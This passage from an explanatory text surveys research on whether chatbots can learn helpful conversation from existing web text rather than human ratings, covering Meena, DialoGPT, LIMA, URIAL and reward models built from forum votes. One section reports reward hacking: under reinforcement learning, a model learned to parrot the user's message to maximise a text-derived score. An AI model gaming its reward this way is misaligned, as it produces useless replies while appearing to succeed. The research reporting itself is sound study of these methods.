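In the carpet example, the text's unpredictability is 0.90, which is the lowest loss any model can achieve. The policy trained on rewards has a loss of 2.01, so its mismatch is 1.11. A mismatch can arise because a model favors good answers over common ones, or because it can't follow the conversation. The versions of Meena differed mainly in how well they had learned to follow a conversation, so the better predictors also gave more sensible replies.

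Reducing the mismatch to zero would make a model talk like the people in its training text. Adiwardana and colleagues had real human conversations judged the same way, and the conversations scored 86%. The researchers suggest that a chatbot could approach this score through better prediction alone, though they don't know whether the trend continues at lower perplexities. Nothing in the next-token objective would train it to exceed that level.

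Adiwardana and colleagues also found that the most probable reply is often not the best one. Meena generated several replies to each message and kept the one with the highest probability, adjusted for length. Choosing from 20 replies instead of generating one raised the score by about 10 percentage points, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20.

Beam search, which looks directly for the most probable replies, did even worse. When the model was asked "Why do you like the ocean?", its ten most probable replies were all variations on "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean, I love it." Random sampling produced replies about snorkelling and the smell of the sea. Favouring probable replies helps to weed out nonsense, but beyond some point a higher probability no longer indicates a better reply. The researchers suggested trying other ways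 of ranking replies, such as a reward model.

### Replies that nobody has judged

Existing text contains judgements, but they are about what other people wrote. If somebody on a forum recommends bleach for a wine stain, the next person may warn that it ruins wool. Some sites also let readers vote on replies, and later researchers have used those votes as a source of comparisons. A model will almost never write exactly what those people wrote. At a perplexity of 10.2, its chance of producing a typical 20-token human reply is about 1 in 10²⁰.

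The model can still learn something from judgements of similar replies. A warning about bleach in one thread may make it less likely to recommend bleach in another. But raters judge the replies the model tends to write, including odd mistakes that no person would make, so nobody on a forum has corrected them.

Some threads also contain alternative replies to the same message, though the text doesn't show which is best. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe a chatbot that Microsoft trained on conversations from Reddit, a discussion site. For one test, they collected 2,208 conversations in which at least six people had replied to the same message. They set aside one human reply from each and measured how much its wording overlapped with that of the other five. The human replies scored 3.1% on BLEU, a standard measure of this overlap, while the best version of DialoGPT scored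 6.1%.

The chatbot's replies weren't better than the human ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that training pulls a model towards the middle of the likely replies, "averaging out" their differences. A person's reply may be unusual and still be good. The thread contained several replies but nothing to show which were better, so the model learned what they had in common.

The researchers then tried to compute a judgement from the text itself. They trained a second model to guess the user's message from the reply. "I don't know" could follow thousands of messages, so the original is hard to guess and the reply gets a low score. A reply about the best beaches in Fiji makes the message much easier to guess. DialoGPT wrote 16 replies to each message, and the program kept the one with the highest score.

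When judges compared the chosen replies with real ones from Reddit, they found the chatbot's more human-like 50% of the time and the real ones 46% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because many of the real replies were eccentric or referred to jokes the judges didn't know. For example, one judge said that "I was today years old when I realized this", a popular internet joke, didn't sound human.

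The same score failed when the researchers used it as a reward for reinforcement learning. The score rose steadily, but the model ended up repeating the user's message. These replies scored almost perfectly because a message is easiest to guess from a copy of it. Human raters would have rejected them.

The parroting shows that the score measured whether a reply was related to the message, not whether it was useful. When the program chose from 16 ordinary replies, the related ones tended to be useful too, but once training could change the replies themselves, it produced related replies that were no use. This experiment doesn't prove that a reward derived from text must fail. Zhang and colleagues left regularized training, which limits how far a model can move from its starting point, for future work. InstructGPT's KL penalty is a limit of this kind, and reinforcement learning can also exploit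 a reward model trained on human comparisons.

### What hundreds of millions of conversations taught

An obvious objection is that the web is full of conversations that developers could use to train a conversational model. Several companies did this before ChatGPT.

Zhang and colleagues started from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and trained it on 147 million exchanges that people had posted on Reddit between 2005 and 2017, about 1.8 billion words. They removed the blandest replies and any messages containing web links or words from a long list of offensive terms. They also left out whole sections of the site that were likely to be offensive.

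In tests with a single reply, DialoGPT came close to human performance. Judges found its reply more human-like than a real person's 45% of the time and less human-like 50% of the time. It answered some factual questions correctly, such as who the first US president was and that water boils at about 212 °F, but it answered "A black and white striped cat" when asked which animal has black and white stripes.

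Microsoft's chatbot did much worse in longer conversations. Adiwardana and colleagues found that only 57% of its replies made sense and 39% were specific, though they had to write their own program for choosing its replies. Microsoft had withheld its program because the chatbot sometimes produced toxic text, despite the filtering. Zhang and colleagues also warned that the chatbot might agree with unethical or offensive statements.

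Google used far more data for Meena. Its training set had 40 billion words and contained 867 million replies, each with up to seven earlier turns of conversation. Google trained the 2.6-billion-parameter model on this data 164 times over, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as GPT-3 processed in pretraining. The table shows how the chatbots and people scored in free conversation.

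| | Average of sensible and specific replies |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, with improved selection of replies | 79% |
| Meena | 72% |
| Cleverbot and Mitsuku (older chatbots) | 56% each |
| DialoGPT | 48% |

Meena could carry on a joke over several turns. It told one user that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "Bovine sciences" and, when the user asked about horses, replied that they go to "Hayvard". The researchers couldn't find this joke in the training data.

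In about a third of conversations, the basic version of Meena also repeated itself towards the end. After one user asked whether it was lying about wanting to visit Paris, it replied four times in a row that it would love to go to Japan, the last time in answer to "where else?" The researchers added a rule that rejected replies containing long stretches of text from earlier turns. This seemed to solve most of the problem, and it accounted for 5 of the 7 points between the two versions in the table.

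Meena's results rule out the strongest version of the claim, because they show that a model can learn from existing text alone to take turns, stay on topic and hold a casual conversation nearly as well as a person. But the researchers mostly tested casual conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues note that their fixed set of test conversations left out basic arithmetic and factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah is. Few people on social media explain such things to strangers, and explaining them would not have raised Meena's score.

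Later chatbots combined existing conversations with data that people produced to train them. Facebook's BlenderBot, released in 2020, learned first from Reddit and then from conversations that crowdworkers had written to show personality, knowledge and empathy. Google's method for LaMDA, which followed Meena, was closer to OpenAI's. Crowdworkers judged the model's replies against a list of safety objectives, and Google fine-tuned the model on these judgements. According to *LaMDA* (2022), the data from human annotators amounted to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data but made the model noticeably safer and better at conversation.

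InstructGPT's set of demonstrations was similarly small, about 0.0002% of the length of GPT-3's pretraining text. So two companies independently found that a very small amount of human work added something that a huge amount of existing text had not. *LaMDA* reports that even with the labels, the model could still misrepresent the sources it relied on, and rare kinds of inappropriate reply remained a problem. It also describes collecting the data as expensive, slow and complex.

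Schulman told Patel that Meena and LaMDA were really good at chat. But judging by the examples in Google's papers, he thought people used them mostly for fun, with the model playing a character. They weren't much help with tasks such as reorganizing code.

### A character that people had hardly written

A base model continues a text in the style of whoever seems to have written it. Schulman gave Talk RL the example of a prompt that might come from WallStreetBets, a rowdy Reddit forum about share trading, or from the *New York Times*. The model has to work out which is more likely, because the continuations would be very different. So it can write as a helpful AI assistant only if its training text contains one, or at least enough related characters for the model to piece one together.

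Meena's replies show what kind of speakers its training text contained. One reply to a user included the claim that it had heard a joke in the food court at the mall. In different samples, its answers to a question about the ocean included claims to live in California, to have grown up in the desert and to be studying marine biology in Hawaii. In another test, its reply to a mention of Fiji was that it had been there once and had never been anywhere more beautiful.

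Crowdworkers marked the Fiji reply as sensible and specific, as the instructions required. Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to measure how human-like a chatbot was, and a person might well say it. Coming from an assistant that people rely on, however, the statement is false. Matching the conversations more closely wouldn't have corrected it, because the people who wrote them really had been to Fiji.

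Existing text contained much of what an assistant needs. Manuals explain procedures, advice columns answer strangers politely, and programmers help each other on forums. Fiction has plenty of AI characters, but it rarely shows them working through routine tasks like fixing a spreadsheet. Few texts had a single speaker who did all these things, answered every question put to it, and said plainly that it was a program and couldn't, for example, send email.

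Existing text also has few examples of some kinds of behavior because people seldom write them down. Schulman told Talk RL that the web has plenty of essays and chats but little text that shows how to carry out a process with many steps. It therefore wasn't obvious, when his team began work on WebGPT, that a language model could learn to search the web, follow links and collect quotations. People who publish what they found usually leave out the searches and clicks that led them to it.

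The best evidence that the choice of text matters is the comparison with FLAN and T0, the two collections of standard language-processing tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on each collection, using roughly 80 times as many examples as they had demonstrations. Both models did worse than the SFT model and only about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

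InstructGPT was also trained on rankings, so those last two figures don't show the effect of the text alone. The comparison with the SFT model is fairer. All three models began as GPT-3 and trained on the next-token loss, and the researchers used the reward model to choose the best version of each, so the difference must come mainly from the examples. Ouyang and colleagues blame the collections' lack of variety as well as their focus on tasks that a program can mark. It is hard to assemble a public dataset with as many different kinds of request as real users make.

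This result weakens the argument about the objective but supports the argument about the missing character. Training with the next-token loss produced a fairly helpful model once the text included about 13,000 examples of the right kind. At least some of what existing text lacked was therefore more examples of this kind, which paid writers could produce in a few months.

### What the model doesn't know

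An assistant should also say when it doesn't know something, but learning to predict existing text doesn't reliably teach this. Suppose that in existing text, 2% of replies to questions about films are some version of "no idea" and the other 98% give the right title. One model has learned the title of a particular film, and another hasn't. If neither can tell from the question how likely people are to know the answer, both get the lowest loss by giving "no idea" a probability of 2%. The first puts the remaining 98% on the correct title. The second spreads it over several plausible-sounding titles, so it will nearly always give a confident answer that is probably wrong.

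The 2% reflects how often people don't know the answer, or at least how often they say so, regardless of what the model knows. Demonstrations have the same mismatch, except that their writers are 40 contractors instead of millions of strangers.

Early chatbots could give acceptable replies that meant very little. Adiwardana and colleagues mention that some models trained on conversations reply "I don't know" to all sorts of messages, because that is nearly always acceptable. To show how easily such replies could score well on a test, they made a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's on the same test.

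People can write about some of a model's limits before it exists, such as its not knowing about events after its training. Schulman said that OpenAI had trained its instruction-following models to recognize this limit, and that they also handled simple questions well because these were at the core of their knowledge. They had more trouble with questions at the edge of it. Nobody can list those questions before training, because what a model knows depends on that training. Developers could test the finished model, record which questions it gets wrong and train it on the results, but those results would be new text made from the model's own answers.

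Pretraining gives a model some information about its own uncertainty. Schulman told Talk RL that the next-token loss strongly favors accurate probabilities. A model that spreads its probability over five film titles is, in a sense, already uncertain about the answer. Schulman therefore thought it should be possible to get a model to express its doubts about as well as a person does, though he expected practical difficulties. Existing text does not teach the model to connect that uncertainty with the words "I don't know".

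Goldberg gives an example in which this problem remains even though the text contains a suitable character. After ChatGPT's release, other developers began to train their own base models on its answers. The speaker in these answers is a helpful AI assistant that sometimes admits ignorance. But those admissions reflect gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge, and the new models have different gaps.

| | The new model knows the fact | The new model doesn't know it |
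|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave the answer | Learns to answer | Learns to make up an answer |
| ChatGPT said it didn't know | Learns to withhold what it knows | Learns to admit it doesn't know |

Goldberg expects this kind of copying to work well for following instructions but badly for questions that depend on the model's memory. He offers no measurements. The size of the effect probably depends on how different the two models are. If they had learned the same facts, the two harmful cases would disappear.

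### How much better text could change

If every conversation on the web showed an excellent assistant helping a stranger, a model that matched the text would have the missing character to imitate, and it would answer the carpet question helpfully nearly every time. The web has moved a little in this direction since 2022, because people have posted so many of their conversations with ChatGPT. The lack of a suitable speaker was specific to the text available at the time, and each year it becomes a weaker argument that existing text can't supply the signal.

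The objective would still reward common replies over good ones because of the mathematics of the loss, but the harm would depend on how many of the answers in the text were helpful. If only 10% were, the problem would be serious. At 95%, most users would hardly notice it, and it would matter mainly to developers who wanted a model to do better than its text. For example, if one answer in a hundred were brilliant and the rest good, the model would give a brilliant answer about once in a hundred tries.

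Even perfect conversations couldn't include a verdict on a reply the model hasn't written yet, or a list of the facts it will have learned by the end of its training. To fill these two gaps, the model has to produce answers, and someone or something has to check them. Neither argument shows that the checker must be a person. A program could check a film's title, for example, by looking it up in an encyclopedia that people wrote long before the model existed.

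## How much conversational behaviour is already in a model trained on text?

People can judge a model's own replies only after pretraining, but by then the model may have little left to learn from those judgments. A good reply to the carpet question depends on form, knowledge and consistency. The reply has to answer the question and then stop, instead of adding more questions. It has to reflect the facts that salt soaks up wine and bleach ruins wool. The model also has to give a good answer every time, rather than one time in ten. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get all three from base models with little or no extra training, and have had much more success with form and knowledge than with consistency.

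### Nine examples and no training

In *In-Context Alignment*, Han (2023) used a base model from Meta's Llama 2 family and changed only the prompt. For each test question, a search program picked about nine of the most similar questions from a pool of 9,716 and put them in the prompt with their answers. The model then continued the prompt with its own answer. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 300 test questions with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

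| Model | Extra training | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, question alone | None | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, about 11 random examples | None | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, about 9 similar examples | None | 78.4% |
| Guanaco 13B | 9,000 demonstrations | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | About 3 million demonstrations and comparisons (Han's estimate) | 84.1% |

The examples raised the win rate sevenfold, and about three quarters of the gain came from showing the model any examples at all. The prompted model did almost as well as the chat version, which had been through several rounds of RLHF. The gap was wider against a stronger opponent, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, which the prompted model beat or tied in 38% of comparisons and the chat version in 58%.

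### Where a base model and its chat version differ

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and chat models token by token. They had a chat model write a reply, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how high it ranked the chat model's choice.

Suppose the chat model answers the carpet question with "To remove the stain, blot it." Given only the question, the base model might rank "To" seventh, behind tokens that begin another question. Once "To" has been added, the base model may well rank "remove" first, as the chat model did.

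Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The lower-ranked tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Most words that carried facts were also the base model's first choice. The two models differed most at the start of a reply and less as it went on.

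These percentages make the models look more alike than their replies would, because the base model always continued from the chat model's words instead of its own. If the base model had a 77.7% chance of agreeing with the chat model at each position, independent of the other positions, it would write the same first 20 tokens only 0.6% of the time (0.777²⁰).

Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the style without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts the same general instructions and three fixed examples before every question, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI's models scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety.

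| Average score | No examples | URIAL | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

ChatGPT scored 4.75 on the same test. For Llama 2 7B, the examples improved safety the most, raising its score from 1.57 to 4.29. One of the three examples paired a request for the best way to torture a friend who had stolen money with a reply that sympathized and suggested something better. Lin and colleagues expect models to still need training for coding, mathematics and work as an agent, and they don't propose that URIAL replace training everywhere.

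### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the largest version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on only 1,000 demonstrations, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. People had written three quarters of these for other purposes: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites; 200 how-to articles from wikiHow; and 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing. The researchers wrote 200 more and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks.

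Although the set had only a thousand examples, its replies averaged about 685 tokens and totalled some 685,000, compared with roughly 555,000 in InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots from April 2023, all long since replaced. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003 (the model in Han's test), 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's reply in the remaining 57% of comparisons with that model.

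The DaVinci003 result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a chatbot needs human ratings, because OpenAI had used them for DaVinci003 and Zhou and colleagues had used none. But the two systems started from different base models, so the comparison isn't controlled.

Zhou and colleagues explain their results by proposing that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people, out of those it has already learned. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for the later training. In a test with a smaller model, they increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, and ChatGPT's ratings of its replies did not improve.

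### The form of a reply

Later experiments removed even more of the training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's replies without the questions, so the training never paired an answer with a question. The model still answered new questions. In comparisons judged by another model, its replies beat those of a normally fine-tuned copy 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model's replies beat the fine-tuned copy's only 2.4% of the time.

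Training on replies alone works because pretraining had already taught the model which answers go with which questions. Hewitt and colleagues gave base models an instruction and compared the probability of its real reply with that of a good reply to a different instruction. For Llama 2, the real reply was more probable 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after fine-tuning (77.4%). A base model rarely writes either reply, because other continuations are more probable. The training makes helpful answers in general more probable, and the right one is usually already more probable than the others.

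*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which human evaluators accepted about 90% of the replies from a 9-billion-parameter model trained on replies without the questions. Including the questions improved results on a test that splits each request into separate requirements. Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of the requirements after normal fine-tuning and 69% after training on replies alone.

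The training replies don't have to resemble an assistant's. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 only on poems, using each poem's title as the request. The model then won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests and could write a recipe or a biography when asked. Fine-tuning on chess games had no such effect, with a win rate of 2.1%.

They also tried three handwritten rules that adjust the base model's probabilities while it generates text. One gradually makes the reply more likely to end, another penalizes repetition, and the third changes the probabilities of the same 15 words at every position. With these rules and no further training, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, which is well below 50% but ten times the base model's rate. For these models, at least, slight changes to the probabilities were enough to produce answers instead of more questions.

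*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this idea measurable by estimating how long a program must be to bring a given model to a given level on a task. A few kilobytes, about the length of URIAL's prompt, were sometimes enough to get strong results from a pretrained model in mathematics, translation or instruction following, but often the program had to be megabytes or gigabytes long. After post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, the ability is accessible after pretraining, and post-training makes it much easier to access.

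### The ability to answer

A program of several gigabytes could contain a great deal more than a choice of format. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples and measured their accuracy in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy followed a power law:

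accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. Every doubling of D multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 4, for instance, each doubling would raise accuracy by 19%, so 20% would become 24% and then 28%. (The law has to fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more training.

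They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both on new problems.

| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o preferred this model's reply | 84.4% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong, presumably because its replies looked more like a chatbot's. Han, Lin and Hewitt all used models as judges, so some of their win rates may reflect presentation more than substance. This problem affects Zhou and colleagues' results less because crowdworkers judged LIMA, though people can also mistake a well-presented answer for a correct one.

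School mathematics is a hard test of the hypothesis and an unusual task for a chatbot. Instruction following is closer to conversation, but the power law fitted it less consistently. The experiment also does not show whether the extra examples created an ability to reason or made an existing one more reliable.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the change from alignment is shallow in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which produces the token probabilities, and trained that layer to match the chat version. This training can change which tokens the model favors, but not how the earlier layers process the meaning of a text.

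| | Base model | Last layer changed | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The last layer alone gave the full improvement in avoiding toxic and harmful replies, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. In one problem about a bakery, the altered model set out its steps as neatly as the chat version, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Because a single wrong digit can make an answer wrong, a count of changed tokens is a poor measure of whether the answer is right.

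Existing text may be unable to teach even a shallow change. The last layer learned from the chat version, which had learned from human ratings. Simpler methods recovered much less. For the 7B model, URIAL's examples raised the share of true and informative answers from 34% to 41%, and fine-tuning on LIMA's examples raised it to 42%.

Post-training can also change more than the last layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines models that became worse at judging a text after post-training, although most of them still represented the relevant information internally. It traces the change to weights in the early layers. This is evidence against a purely superficial effect, but it comes from one specialized kind of judgement and isn't about helpful conversation.

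### The better reply every time

Most of these tests consist of one question and one scored answer. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which every question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores the model's answers out of 10. The paper compared base models given the URIAL prompt with versions tuned by their developers.

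| | First question: URIAL | First question: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted models did fairly well on first questions, and prompted Llama 2 70B beat its tuned version. On follow-up questions, prompted GPT-4 scored four points below its tuned version. Lin and colleagues had included Llama 2 70B in their tests, so their choice of models seems to have made prompting look better than it generally is.

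Part of the weakness comes from the examples, which all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up to each example, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, closing about half the gap to the tuned model's 7.73. Fine-tuning shows the same effect. LIMA, trained without any dialogues, failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. With 30 dialogues added to its training set, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Continuing a conversation seems to be another matter of form that a few examples can bring out.

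The remaining gap is harder to close with a prompt. Adding examples to the prompt improved the first answer only up to about 10 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning on the same examples kept giving better results up to 4,000, and it also improved answers to follow-ups, even though the examples contained no follow-ups.

The quality of a tuned model's replies also depends much less on chance. Zhao and colleagues found that an untuned Mistral 7B, given no examples, scored 6.61 on first questions when the program always took the most probable token and discouraged repetition. URIAL's examples raised this only to 7.00. At higher temperatures, the base model's score depended heavily on the settings, whereas the tuned version did well at every setting. This base model's most probable reply was apparently often a good one, but much of the remaining probability was on bad replies. Tuning moved most of that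 probability to good ones.

Han asked the prompted Llama 2 70B to "roast" the user brutally and with swearing. It declined politely in one sample and produced a stream of abuse in another, though both replies were in the form of an answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can get a weak reply. Chen and colleagues found that training Llama 2 7B on LIMA's examples made it more harmful. Its average harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while the chat version scored 1.00. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples dealt with malicious or toxic requests, so the model had mostly learned to answer whatever it received.

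A few words may be enough to narrow the range of a base model's replies. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), an untuned Llama 3 70B wrote most of each reply, and a much smaller tuned model supplied a single word whenever the large model had no clearly most likely next word. A few of these words, often ones like "Sure", narrowed the range of likely continuations to what is typical of tuned models. But a model with a narrow range could still give the same mediocre advice every time. Giving consistently good replies also requires some measure of which replies are better.

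### Who chose the examples?

None of these base models was trained on human rankings, but human judgement still influenced their answers through the examples in their prompts. In Han's experiment, all 9,716 example answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The untuned Llama 2 was therefore continuing a document full of replies from a model trained with human feedback. When Llama 2 declined to swear at the user, the two most similar examples in its prompt were requests that ChatGPT had refused.

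Lin and colleagues styled their three examples after ChatGPT's replies, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. They suggest that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from human feedback. If so, three examples can convey a preference that OpenAI needed many comparisons to collect.

LIMA depends less on other chatbots and more on selecting good examples. Zhou and colleagues took only the top-voted answer to a Stack Exchange question, and only if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other posts. They didn't trust votes on Reddit, where jokes often get more votes than serious answers, so they picked those examples by hand. They also chose the final version of the model by reading its replies to 50 prompts, because its loss on new text was a poor guide to quality, as it had been for InstructGPT.

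They also measured how much some of this selection helped. A 7B model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher, on a scale from 1 to 6, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The filter combined votes with rules about style, so the half point doesn't measure the effect of votes alone. Still, people had written both sets of answers for other purposes, and only the selection differed.

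Hewitt's poems and handwritten rules limit this objection. They contained no judged answers to ordinary questions, but the model still answered such questions, so human selection can't be the source of that ability. Selection could much more plausibly explain the difference between winning a quarter of comparisons and winning half.

LIMA weakens one version of the claim that ChatGPT needed human feedback to learn to converse. A developer with a good base model and well-chosen existing text could build a fairly good chatbot without asking anyone to rank its replies. This approach still relied on human judgement, through the votes of Stack Exchange users and the taste of the researchers, but they were judging other people's writing rather than the model's replies.

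### Have the base models learned from ChatGPT?

A base model pretrained on web pages from after ChatGPT's release may have learned from the many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted. If it acts like a helpful assistant when prompted, it could be imitating behaviour that RLHF produced in ChatGPT. *Task Contamination* (2023) warns more generally that a model will seem better than it is at learning a task from a few examples if its pretraining text included examples of that task.

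The base models in the earliest experiments can't have learned from ChatGPT's conversations, because their training data ends before its release in November 2022. *Task Contamination* lists August 2022 as the cutoff for LLaMA, the base model for LIMA. Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for the pretraining data of Llama 2, which was the base model in Han's experiment and in the Llama 2 results from Lin, Hewitt and Chen.

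It is unclear how much conversational behaviour newer models learn from ordinary text, because, as Hewitt and colleagues note, developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining on purpose. They repeated their experiment with OLMo, an open model whose developers had not intentionally done this. Trained on replies alone, OLMo won 43.7% of comparisons, almost the same as Llama 2. The repeat experiment controls for deliberate additions, but not for chatbot text that came in with ordinary web pages.

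An article written by a chatbot may teach the next base model some of the chatbot's manner, even if the article contains no conversations. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) supports this possibility by comparing two kinds of training text without instructions. Fine-tuning on ordinary web pages did not improve a model's MT-Bench score, but fine-tuning on passages that language models had continued did.

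The scores from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much chatbot-written text in the pretraining data helps. Llama 3's pretraining data includes text from after ChatGPT's release, and Llama 2's doesn't. With the same URIAL prompt, the first-question score rose from 5.75 for the small Llama 2 to 6.84 for the small Llama 3. Between the 70B versions it rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, and the follow-up score fell. If chatbot text had made base models much easier to turn into assistants, both sizes should have improved clearly, especially since Llama 3 was the stronger model in general. This is weak evidence, though, because the two generations differ in many ways. A proper test would pretrain two models on the same text, with and without the parts that chatbots wrote, and none of these studies did that.

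Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained only on text from before 1931, so its pretraining included no chatbot text. According to its model card, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, they made a conversational version by fine-tuning it on examples extracted from etiquette manuals, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and poetry collections. A base model can therefore learn to converse from demonstrations taken from old books, without having seen chatbot text in pretraining. The developers then improved its replies with online DPO, using a language model as the judge, so no person had to rank the replies. Unless that judge had also learned only from old books, this step introduced modern preferences.

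## Can a model trained on text do the raters' job?

Existing text contains millions of judgments about what people wrote. It can't contain judgments about replies that a model hasn't written yet, but a reward model trained on the existing judgments can score any text, including a chatbot's latest reply. Developers can also ask a language model which of two replies is better. In both cases, a model that learned mostly from text does work that OpenAI paid raters to do for ChatGPT.

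### Turning votes into comparisons

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built comparisons out of votes. They worked at Anthropic, the company that later released Claude, and gave each answer on Stack Exchange a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

An accepted answer recommending salt with 30 upvotes would score 6, and another answer recommending soda water with 3 upvotes would score 2. Answers with more downvotes than upvotes scored −1. For each question, the researchers drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher one as better, which gave 5.8 million pairs. They added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, where they compared a passage before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism.

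The researchers first trained reward models on these pairs, then on a small set of comparisons for a particular task, such as choosing the better of two summaries. With 500 task comparisons, training on the pairs first clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still benefited, but less. Training on votes therefore mainly reduces the number of comparisons a developer has to collect.

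A reward model trained only to pick the winner of each pair didn't transfer well to other tasks. It transferred much better when the researchers also trained it to predict each next token of the winning text. They suspect that without this extra training the model learned shortcuts, such as judging by length. Labeling each text as good or bad, instead of ranking the two, raised accuracy by about 5 points with 500 task comparisons. They think the model may have to unlearn a detailed ranking learned from one website when new raters use different standards.

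In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this on a larger scale at the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, then on other preference datasets of three sizes. The table shows how often the largest reward model chose the right reply.

| | 7,000 pairs | Votes, then 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
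|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding well-written but flawed replies | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Choosing correct mathematics answers | 69.9% | 77.2% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| Predicting chatbot users' choices | 64.8% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

On 16 of the 18 tests, a reward model trained first on votes did better with 7,000 pairs than one trained without votes did with 100,000. The votes clearly saved a lot of labelling, but the saving may not be exactly 93,000 comparisons, because the datasets also differ in quality. Trained annotators labelled the smallest, and a language model labelled the middle one.

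### What a vote measures

A vote records that a reader liked a post, but that reader usually hadn't asked the question and may never have tried the advice. Votes also accumulate over time, which gives early comments an advantage. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has about 385,000 examples from Reddit, corrects for this. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that the dataset treats one comment as better than another only if the first has more votes and hasn't been visible for longer.

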